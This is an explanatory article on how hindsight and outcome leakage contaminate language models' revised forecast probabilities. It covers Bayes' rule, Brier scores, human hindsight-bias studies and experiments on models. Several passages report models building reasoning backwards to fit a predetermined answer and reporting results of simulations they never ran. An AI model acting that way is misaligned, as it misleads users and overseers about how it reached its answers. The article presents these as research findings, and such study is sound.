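# Detecting Hindsight in Language Models' Revised Probabilities

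## What makes a revised probability contaminated by hindsight?

When a language model is asked to forecast an event, such as whether a bill will become law by June, it states a probability and usually revises it after reading something relevant. Researchers mostly test this ability on past events because they can check the answers immediately. But a model's probability may move towards the truth either because the model inferred well from new evidence or because it had already been exposed to information about the outcome. The human version of this problem is hindsight bias, which *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news writing, defines as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand.

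Suppose a model forecasts whether a parliament will pass a budget bill by 30 June. On 1 March it gives a probability of 30%. It then reads a news item from 10 March reporting that the finance committee has approved the bill, and it raises its probability to 73%. The bill passes on 20 June. The revision (the change in the model's stated probability for this question) was in the right direction, and arithmetic can partly determine whether it was too large.

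The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out the rule in a form that suits this case. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 30% means odds of 3 to 7. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the event will happen, divided by how probable it is if the event will not. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

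new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Say the committee approves 80% of the bills that go on to pass and 40% of the bills that go on to fail. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, and the probability rises from 30% to about 46%. The news item justifies this rise of 16 points, but the model's probability rose by 43 points, to 73%. The other 27 points need another explanation. For the news alone to justify 73%, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 6.3, so the committee would have to approve only about 13% of the bills that later fail.

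In real cases, the evaluator isn't given a likelihood ratio. Someone who knows this parliament well might defend a ratio of 3, which gives 56%. So the 27 points are a reason to look for hindsight, but not yet proof of it.

### The dates that matter

Now suppose that the model did none of this in March. An evaluator ran the whole exercise in November, posing the question as if the date were March and supplying the news item at the right moment. The calendar looks like this:

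| Date | What happens | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Information allowed for the 30% forecast ends | As-of date of the earlier forecast |
| 11 March | Information allowed for the 73% forecast ends | As-of date of the later forecast |
| 20 June | The bill passes | Resolution date |
| 31 August | The model's training data ends, according to its developer | Training cutoff |
| 15 November | The evaluator runs the test | |

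A test of this kind is a backtest, which some researchers call retrodiction or pastcasting. In a live forecast, by contrast, the evaluator records the forecast before the outcome exists. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live forecasting the gold standard, but scores can take months or years, and developers want to compare new models now.

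In the example, the resolution date falls after the as-of dates but before the training cutoff, so hindsight can contaminate the revised probabilities. The model's training data covers ten weeks in which journalists could write about the new budget. If the cutoff were 31 January instead, no training text could have reported the vote (assuming the stated cutoff is accurate, which Paleka and colleagues warn against taking for granted).

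Leakage is information about the outcome that reaches a forecast even though it was not available at the as-of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trace it to a common cause, which is that later events both settle the outcome and produce text on which the model trains. This text need not involve the test question. For example, a July article about how a ministry plans to spend its new money reveals that the ministry got the money.

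An outcome can enter a forecast in four ways. The training data may contain it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes experiments by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced past economic figures almost digit for digit. Retrieved text may contain it, for example when a search limited to early March returns a page that its owner rewrote in July. The question may reveal it, through its wording or because the evaluator chose to include the question among settled ones. The conversation may also reveal it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude.ai, which reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

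The honest forecast is the probability that the same model would give using only information available at the as-of date. It can differ from the 46% given by Bayes' rule, which is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from a starting point of 30% and a likelihood ratio of 2. An actual model may have biases, so its honest forecast could be 46%, 60% or, if it overreacts to committee votes, 73%.

The outcome may also have influenced the initial 30%, since it came from the same model in the same November. Recall may still show up mainly in the later forecast because the news item works as a cue. Paleka and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it had no record of a meeting. When a system prompt put its cutoff at November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This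 small change in the prompt altered the answer, though Paleka and colleagues add that the model may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

### Leakage, incoherence and rationalisation

A model with no knowledge of the outcome can also get from 30% to 73% by updating badly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating with no real-world outcome to leak, using fictional protein classes with invented names and random properties. They gave each model the starting probabilities, the exact likelihoods and a run of experimental results, then compared its answers with the correct Bayesian ones. Without a reasoning mode, all five models drifted far from the correct probabilities after only a few results. The newer ones often identified the right protein as the most likely but gave it too much or too little probability.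 Answering 73% instead of 46% would be an error of this kind.

Incoherence of this sort is becoming a less convincing explanation, at least for strong models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. In the protein test, recent models with reasoning switched on came close to the exact answer. Not all errors are overreactions. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that three small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 made poor use of news, and that telling them what human forecasters thought at the time brought no measurable improvement.

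It matters a good deal whether the two forecasts come from the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of logically related future events, then checked whether a gambler could guarantee a profit by betting at odds set by those probabilities, known as a Dutch book. A model that gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to its opposite can be exploited this way. When the researchers asked in separate chats, the models were exploitable in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for its smaller Gemma 4. If the 30% and the 73% come from separate chats, some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with the committee or the vote in June.

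Rationalisation is a fault in the explanation, and the probability itself may still be sound. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines post-hoc reasoning as steps that a model constructs backwards to justify a predetermined answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A model that knows the budget passed could likewise work backwards to the committee vote and write that committee approval nearly always settles the matter in this parliament. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal state towards a wrong answer, and the model stated either false premises that supported the answer or true premises from which the answer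 did not follow.

A model can give a false explanation for its forecast even when the outcome has not leaked. In a harder version of the protein test, where the correct probabilities require numerical simulation, models without access to code reported the output of simulations they had never run. A sensible explanation, in turn, does not rule out leakage. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) studied models instructed to disregard what they knew about events after a given date. Even when their reasoning contained no visible reference to later events, their forecasts could still differ from those made without that knowledge.

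Leakage and incoherence differ in how the forecast would respond to a different outcome. Suppose the bill had failed in June, but everything up to 11 March, including the committee vote, had been the same. A model that merely overreacts to committee votes would still give 73%. A model drawing on the outcome would give less than its honest forecast, because it would be recalling a failure. A model that rationalises could find reasons for either number in its explanation. An evaluator sees only one outcome for any single question, but the difference can become visible over many questions. Overreaction moves forecasts too far in the direction of the news, even when the news misleads, while leakage moves them towards what happened, even when the news pointed elsewhere.

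### Why a good score does not settle it

The usual way to judge a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Since the bill passed, 30% scores 0.49, 46% scores 0.29, and the suspicious forecast of 73% scores best, at 0.07.

The Brier score has a property that makes it look like a safeguard. It is strictly proper, which, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain, means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief and does worse by stating anything else. A line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is

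(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, which is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the expected score. For example, someone who believes 46% expects a score of about 0.25 if they state 46% and 0.32 if they state 73%.

But this guarantee covers only whether the stated probability matches the model's belief, however that belief arose. If a model's belief is 73% because it partly memorized the result of the vote, it still gets its best expected score by stating 73%, even though that number reflects leaked information.

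Calibration is no better at detecting hindsight. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives about 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. In Paleka and colleagues' example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, a forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10% events happened, but has a slightly better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). The uninformed forecaster lacks sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, which Gneiting and Raftery treat as the thing to maximise once calibration holds. A model that recalled every outcome would give 100% to everything that happened and 0% to everything that did not, so it would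 be perfectly sharp and perfectly calibrated without forecasting anything.

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) use the 2022 World Cup to show that a model can score well by remembering the outcome. A current model asked for the winner names Argentina with near-certainty and gets an almost perfect score because it was trained on match reports. Comparing a model with random guessing does little to identify hindsight either. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements for economic forecasters, points out that this comparison assumes a model without knowledge of the outcome would guess at random. But a model with no memory of the outcome can do better than chance if it knows something about economies.

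Testing on more questions does not solve the problem, because a score depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. A model that gives 73% based on excellent evidence and a model that gives 73% from a faint memory of the vote both score 0.07. If their probabilities also match on a thousand other questions, their average scores will be the same. Zhang and Stadie prove more generally that forecasts, outcomes, dates and question difficulty alone are not enough to work out how much leakage has improved a backtest score, however large the sample.

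Subtracting the honest forecast from 73% would give the contribution of leakage. If the honest forecast were also 73%, there would be no leakage. If it were 46%, recall would have carried the model half of the remaining way to certainty (a fraction that Zhang and Stadie call the extraction weight). If it were 30%, the news item would have had no effect, and the whole revision would have come from memory. The evaluator would see the same 73% in all three cases.

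The honest forecast is the probability this model would have stated had it never learned the outcome. Once the outcome has leaked, an evaluator can only estimate that forecast, and how well depends on how the outcome leaked. If it came from a search result or a remark in the conversation, the evaluator can ask again in a fresh chat without that text. The new answer will be a fair approximation, subject to the inconsistency between chats that Filbry and colleagues measured. If the outcome was in the training data, the evaluator cannot remove it because, as Zhang and Stadie put it, one cannot un-train a released model. An older model whose training ended before March would not have seen the vote, but it would be a different and probably weaker forecaster, so its 46% would not show what the newer model would have concluded from the committee's approval.

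## What does research on people show about judging after the outcome is known?

Someone who knows how a war ended can no longer forecast its outcome without that knowledge. Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1970s. They compare the person's judgments with those of people who never heard the ending, or with what the same person wrote down beforehand.

### Telling people how it ended

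*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the experiments that started the field. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event with four possible outcomes. The four events were a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and the cases of two therapy patients. For each event, one group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read a false outcome. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

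These are the average answers for the war, with about 20 students in each group:

| Outcome | Probability from the group told nothing | Probability from the group told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and student groups. The reported outcome's probability was higher in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

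Fischhoff told one group that the British had won and another that the Gurkhas had. Both groups' judgements moved towards the outcome they had heard, so knowledge of the real war cannot explain the shift. An evaluator cannot change the budget bill's outcome to make the same comparison.

The outcome students were told also affected how relevant they found a detail in the passage, that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told that the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among those told nothing and 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

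In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. This is close to what an evaluator asks of a model in a backtest. The average shift was 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 without the instruction, so the instruction removed at most about a seventh of the effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied by case. Students told to ignore a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost the same as the 29.4% from students who had not been told the outcome, but Fischhoff saw no reason for the weaker results on the war other than sampling error.

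In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Being told the outcome still raised their guesses by 8.7 points on average.

### Comparing a memory with a record

Unlike Fischhoff's experiments, which compared different people, *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published as a journal article in 1975) compared the same people's answers before and after events. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months after each trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with their original probabilities. If they had forgotten a number, they were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then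 marked which events they believed had happened.

About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. This share rose from 67% after two weeks to 84% after three to six months. Only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had originally said 30% would typically remember about 65% if they believed the event had happened and about 26% if they believed it had not.

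Psychologists call the first kind of study a hypothetical design and the second a memory design (Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage, 2003, *Hindsight bias*). An evaluator can use either design to test a language model, but would use them to answer different questions.

The hypothetical design measures the average effect of knowing the outcome on a group's judgments. People are assigned at random to hear different outcomes, so what they were told must have caused any reliable difference between the groups. But nobody in the informed groups made a forecast without knowing the outcome, so the design cannot show how far any one person moved. A student who was told of a British victory and says 60% might have said the same without being told.

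In the memory design, an evaluator can compare each person's recalled number with the recorded one and measure the error in every answer. This requires a reliable record, which is one reason to write forecasts down before the outcome exists. The cause of the error is harder to establish. People who forget tend to drift towards middling numbers, so a forecast of 5% recalled as 15% may reflect only poor memory. The design also misses hindsight in people who remember their number perfectly but now consider the event to have been inevitable. Fischhoff and Beyth could separate forgetting from hindsight only because recalled forecasts shifted differently for events that had happened and events that had not.

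Making a forecast in advance did not seem to protect students from hindsight bias. Students who had made no forecasts, and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed about the same pattern as those who had.

### How large the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the size of the judgement, which they called small. They estimated that hindsight might change the decisions of 0% to 27% of people, depending on the task and the kind of outcome information. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39). The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35 when the groups are of equal size.

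If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference. The effect is clear across hundreds of people, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether one particular answer is contaminated by hindsight.

Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the height of a mountain, than for other material. The more familiar people are with the subject of the task, the less their judgments shift.

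Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, including its instruction to ignore the outcome, with 890 people and found an average d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; the d across all their comparisons combined was 0.12. Pinto (2024) also failed to replicate the effect. Both of these unsuccessful studies tested for a link with depressive symptoms, so they may have used the same participants, in which case they count as one. On balance, the pooled evidence supports an effect, but its size evidently depends on the material and the people.

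### Why it happens and what reduces it

One explanation for hindsight bias is anchoring, in which people start from a salient number and usually adjust it too little. Fischhoff suggested that someone who knows the outcome may start at 100% and look for reasons to come down. He preferred another explanation, that people immediately fit the outcome into everything else they know about the event. This changes what the details mean to them, so they cannot recover their earlier view.

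Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight bias*, developed a similar idea into a working model of memory. In their model, people who have forgotten their original judgement rebuild it from knowledge that the outcome has updated, but the outcome does not change the memory of the judgement itself.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Peter, who bet that Al Gore would win the 2000 US presidential election and later remembered having picked George W. Bush. Peter compares candidates on one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that separates them. Before the election, he did not know which candidate the economy favoured. He thought Gore lacked charisma but had no view of Bush's. Neither man was a sitting president. Peter therefore chose Gore on the last clue, which was that Gore belonged to the governing party. After Bush won,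 Peter filled in the missing information about charisma by assuming that Bush had it. When he then tried to reconstruct his forgotten choice, he stopped at charisma and concluded that he had picked Bush.

The model accounted for about 75% of the cases in which memories moved towards or away from the outcome. It also fits the finding on familiarity, since people who know more have fewer gaps to fill. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports further support from Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023), who found the bias even when people had not seen the answer and had learned only the true values of other objects in the same domain. Anchoring on the answer cannot easily explain that result.

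The two accounts suggest different remedies. If updated knowledge causes the bias, bringing back the old knowledge should reduce it, and Hoffrage and colleagues did reduce it by helping people retrieve what they knew before the feedback. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes and colleagues reduced it by having people list reasons for the other outcome.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, produce smaller effects. That average includes both effective and ineffective remedies, so it does not refute the successes, but it is a reason to expect little from a remedy that nobody has tested on the task at hand.

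### When the outcome is evidence

Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, gives two arguments that the shift, treated so far as a mistake, is often perfectly rational.

First, outsiders rarely know everything that people knew at the time. A juror who hears that a train derailed has some reason to think that the railway's staff had seen signs of danger, because evidence is more often accurate than misleading. Second, even someone who has all the evidence may be unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion. In Hedden's example, you analyse data on a chemical and a rare cancer but cannot remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version puts an exposed person's risk at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%. If you then learn that the person got the cancer, you should conclude that the first version was probably right.

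One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know what the evidence supports and so would learn nothing from the outcome. Hedden replies that even a perfect reasoner should allow for having made a mistake, and that the rest of us would still be right to shift our judgments, given our limits.

The argument does not say how large the shift should be, but a little algebra does. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay that generalises Hedden's argument, proves that learning of an event should raise your estimate of its earlier probability exactly when you think that probability is correlated with the truth. The rise equals the covariance between the earlier probability and the outcome, divided by the chance of the event. If you also think the earlier probability was well calibrated, this simplifies to

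justified rise = variance of the possible earlier probabilities ÷ their average

In the budget bill example, if you cannot decide whether the committee's approval supported 46% or 56% and consider both equally likely, your average is 51%. When the bill passes, 56% becomes slightly more credible, and your average rises by about half a point. Hedden is right that it should rise, but nothing in this example could justify raising it to 73%.

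Fischhoff's students could justifiably revise their probabilities by more. For an outcome that starts at 25%, a rise of 10.8 points is justified if the student thinks the true probability is equally likely to be, say, 9% or 41%. A student who knows nothing about mountain warfare could well be that unsure. The rise for a British victory, from 33.8% to 57.2%, would require something like an even split between 6% and 62%, which is harder to believe. In 1975 Fischhoff accepted that people can learn from outcomes, but doubted that this explained most of the effect.

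Hedden's argument does not justify every shift. Hedden concedes that people may shift too far, or shift to protect their self-esteem. A shift is also unjustified when the earlier probability is on record. If a student recorded 30% on a questionnaire, the earlier answer was 30%, even though 65% may be a reasonable guess after forgetting it.

A model might likewise learn from the bill's passage that committee votes matter more than it had estimated. That could be good reasoning in November, but if the model applies it to a forecast dated March, it is using information that was not available then.

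Knowing the outcome can also lead people to rate a decision more favourably when it turns out well than when the same decision turns out badly, even when they agree on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this outcome bias in 1988, with only 20 participants in their first experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated that experiment with 692. An evaluator who reads a model's reasoning after the vote could make the same error. The argument for a 30% forecast may look careless once the bill has passed, although it would have looked sensible had the bill failed.

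## Do language models shift their probabilities when told the outcome?

An outcome can reach a forecast in several ways, and a statement in the prompt is the easiest to study. Fischhoff had to compare different students, but an evaluator can get both answers from the same model, one with the outcome in the prompt and one in a fresh chat without it. This comparison doesn't work if the model already learned the outcome in training, so most experiments of this kind use invented or everyday situations.

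### The early evidence

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, ran eight experiments from moral and legal psychology on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One concerned hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, the models showed much larger effects than people did. In ten experiments with 2,043 participants, Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, found that people thought harm had been more probable after a harmful outcome than after a neutral one, and attributed more negligence as a result.

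The effect may be "much larger" in models even if their answers didn't move much further than people's. Almeida and colleagues found that models tended to exaggerate human effects, partly because the models' answers varied less. Psychologists usually calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose that knowing the outcome raises the average answer by 10 points for both people and a model. If the standard deviation is 25 points for people and 5 for the model, the effect size is 0.4 for people and 2 for the model.

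Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias, all based on decisions a manager might face. Each test compared two answers, usually one with the feature that triggers the bias and one without it. The score was usually the difference between the answers divided by the larger one, so a model that moved from 40% to 60% would score 0.33. The average score for hindsight bias was also 0.33. Every model scored above zero, from 0.12 for the smallest Llama to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, while choosing at random scored 0.01. The smallest Llama's low score is weak evidence of good judgment, because it failed to choose an answer in a third of the tests across all the biases.

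A move from 20% to 30% would also score 0.33, so these scores can't be compared with the 10.8-point shift in Fischhoff's students. The scores still show that hindsight effects were common in models released up to 2024, and the study found no clear link between a model's general capability and how biased it was.

### Outcomes that nobody states

In more recent work on medical records, Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), whom Nakayashiki cites, found that models' judgments shift when the models see a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later.

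A patient's record can reveal the diagnosis without stating it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) examined tests in which a model diagnoses real emergency patients from a written case. Test builders usually write these cases from notes that doctors made after they knew the diagnosis. The researchers gave four small models three versions of the same 1,053 cases and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a version based mainly on what the hospital recorded at arrival, 39.7% with a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, and 45.3% with the history in the discharge notes.

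Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all three scores but left the gaps between them almost unchanged. Other words still pointed to the answer, such as "melena" (black stools) in patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors may have had some of this information at the bedside, but the database has no notes of what patients told them on arrival. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper bound on hindsight. Still, an evaluator can't assume that removing "the bill passed" from a background text about the budget removes every clue to the outcome if the writer knew about the vote.

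### Telling a model to set the outcome aside

The closest counterpart to Fischhoff's experiments on current models is one of five experiments in Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. It uses 90 items from COPA, a public set of questions about everyday causes and effects. An item of this type might describe a glass falling onto a tile floor and ask how likely it is that the glass breaks. Each item has two possible outcomes, and the model estimates the probability of each in four conditions, always in a separate chat:

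| Condition | What the prompt contains | What the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The situation | How likely the outcome is |
| Reconstruction with an instruction | The situation, the outcome and an instruction to set the outcome aside | What it would have predicted from the situation alone |
| Reconstruction without the instruction | The situation and the outcome | What it would have predicted |
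| Confirmation | The situation and the outcome | How likely the outcome is, in the same words as in foresight |

In the confirmation condition, the correct answer is 100%, because the prompt states that the outcome happened. This condition checks that the model uses that information. The two reconstruction conditions test for hindsight, and their correct answer is the probability the model gave in foresight.

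Jhang published the analysis plan before collecting the main data. The plan set 5 percentage points as the smallest shift that mattered, and its main test was for an upward shift when the model had been told to set the outcome aside. All four model settings tested this way gave lower probabilities than in foresight. Allowing for sampling error, the average drop was at least 1.23 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.84 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was at least 0.29 points on low reasoning effort and 2.42 on high. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, still gave probabilities 9.2 points too high.

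Removing the instruction to ignore the outcome raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.93 points and those of Flash on high effort by 0.85. Both rises are measured from the estimates made with the instruction, which were below foresight. Sonnet's had been at least 1.84 points below, so without the instruction they were at most about 2 points above foresight. Flash on high effort stayed below foresight even without the instruction.

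This may be overcorrection, in which the model adjusts too much for having been told the outcome. Sonnet's results fit that explanation fairly well. Flash's fit it less well, since removing the instruction left most of the drop in place. The retrospective wording of the question may have lowered the estimates by itself. Jhang lists this as one possible influence, along with earlier exposure to the public items and noise in the foresight answers, but does not settle on a cause.

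A test that looks only for upward shifts would miss a downward one. Suppose a model's forecast for the budget bill is 46% without the outcome. The evaluator tells it the bill passed, asks it to disregard this, and gets 41%. A one-sided test finds no hindsight, but if the model subtracted 5 points because it was told the result, the outcome has still contaminated the forecast. The shift also makes the model look like a worse forecaster than it is, raising its Brier score from 0.29 to 0.35.

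Averages can also hide the problem. If half of a model's answers rise by 10 points and the other half fall by 10, the average shift is zero although every answer is wrong. A better test would check for shifts in both directions and also average their sizes, ignoring sign. It would need a baseline, which the evaluator can get by asking the foresight question twice, without giving the outcome, and measuring how much the answers differ.

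The answer format also mattered. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number raised the shift for Flash on high effort by 4.53 points, a larger change than Sonnet showed when the instruction was dropped. In the confirmation condition, the same format change affected the probabilities that models gave to outcomes they had just been told about. The probability fell by 10.7 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and rose by 4.2 for Sonnet. An evaluator who asks for a single number before disclosure and a range of estimates afterwards could easily mistake the effect of the format for hindsight.

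I would not expect these small shifts to carry over to political forecasts.

Meta-analyses of human studies found smaller shifts on familiar material, and everyday causes and effects are familiar to language models. A model has read about many broken glasses, so learning that another one broke tells it almost nothing new. The outcome of a committee vote in an obscure parliament could change how it interprets the evidence much more. A high foresight probability also limits how far hindsight can raise it. If the foresight probability is 95%, hindsight can add at most 5 points, while an overcorrection can subtract many more.

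### Consulting a copy that has not seen the outcome

People cannot forget information on demand, but a model can query a copy of itself that never received it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) calls this self-blinding. The paper tests GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Some prompts included the person's race and gender, and others left them out.

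Race and gender are not outcomes, but the task resembles the one in a backtest: the model has to recover the answer it would have given without one piece of information. The researchers had the models' real answers to the prompts without race and gender, so they could measure how close each method came. These are the average distances from the truly blind answer, in units of log-odds:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
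|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A second version of the case without them, and an instruction to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| A request to say what it would have decided if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A distance of 1.34 means the odds of a "yes" differ by a factor of about 4, and 3.85 means a factor of about 47. A model that is nearly certain can move this far without changing its answer from yes to no. But every instruction increased the distance, and the request to imagine not knowing, which is closest to what Fischhoff asked of students, increased it most.

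The same instructions partly reduced the average differences between racial groups and between men and women, so the models looked fairer on average even though their individual answers moved further from the blind ones. In some cases the models clearly overcorrected. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 units with no instruction, but disfavoured them by 1.95 units when asked what it would have decided without knowing.

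The researchers then gave each model a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. For Qwen, the figures were 30% and 8%. When told only not to discriminate, both models almost never used it.

Many of the prompts the models wrote for the copy were faulty. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when it was told to ignore them, a third of its prompts revealed the gender through a pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. Sometimes a model sent the case without the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

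When the researchers instead gave the models the answer from a properly blinded copy of themselves, the models mostly adopted it. Their decisions became fairer, and they were swayed less often by users' stated opinions. In a minority of cases, a model overruled its blinded copy in the user's favour, which Christian and Mazor regard as a sign of knowing bias.

An evaluator who controls the prompt can blind the model by starting a fresh chat without the outcome, which avoids the models' faulty redactions. Self-blinding is more useful when a model works alone and comes across the outcome during a task. Even then, the copy has the same training, so the method can only remove what is in the prompt. The model that writes the new prompt also knows the outcome, and Zhu and colleagues' medical cases suggest that its choice of details could reveal the outcome without stating it.

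### When the outcome survives as a lesson

Starting a fresh chat does not help if the model keeps notes. Some AI agents write down lessons after a task and read them before the next one. After the budget vote, an agent might write that committee approval is a reliable sign that a bill will pass in this parliament. If it reads that note while answering a backtest question dated March, it is using information from after June, even if the note doesn't mention the bill.

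Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons let a lucky or unlucky result influence the next decision. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, each with two tools that differed only in their record of success. In one task, the better tool had worked in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. A scripted agent chose the better tool, and the experimenter decided whether the run succeeded or failed. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A new session of the same model received the full record, the result of the last run and one stored note, and chose a tool for the next run.

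One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, compared with 60.4% for the worse tool, so on the record alone there is no reason to switch. After a chance failure, the 11 models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of runs when they had an irrelevant note in memory, and in 11.6% when they had a lesson written from the failure. With a lesson written from a success, the rate was also 0.4%.

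How much of this was an error depends on the information about failures in the record. In half of the tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Switching tools was plainly a mistake in those tasks, and the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points. In the other half, the record did not specify whether failures were independent, and the effect was 18.1 points. Suspecting that the tool had just broken could be reasonable in those tasks, although the lesson added no evidence to what the model already had. The comparison is only descriptive because the two halves used different tasks.

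Bad luck also had a stronger influence than good luck. When the scripted agent chose the worse tool and happened to succeed, the lesson had almost no effect (0.2 points). ReasoningBank's instructions may partly explain this difference. After a failure, the model must work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which encourages outcome bias by implying that something was wrong with the decision.

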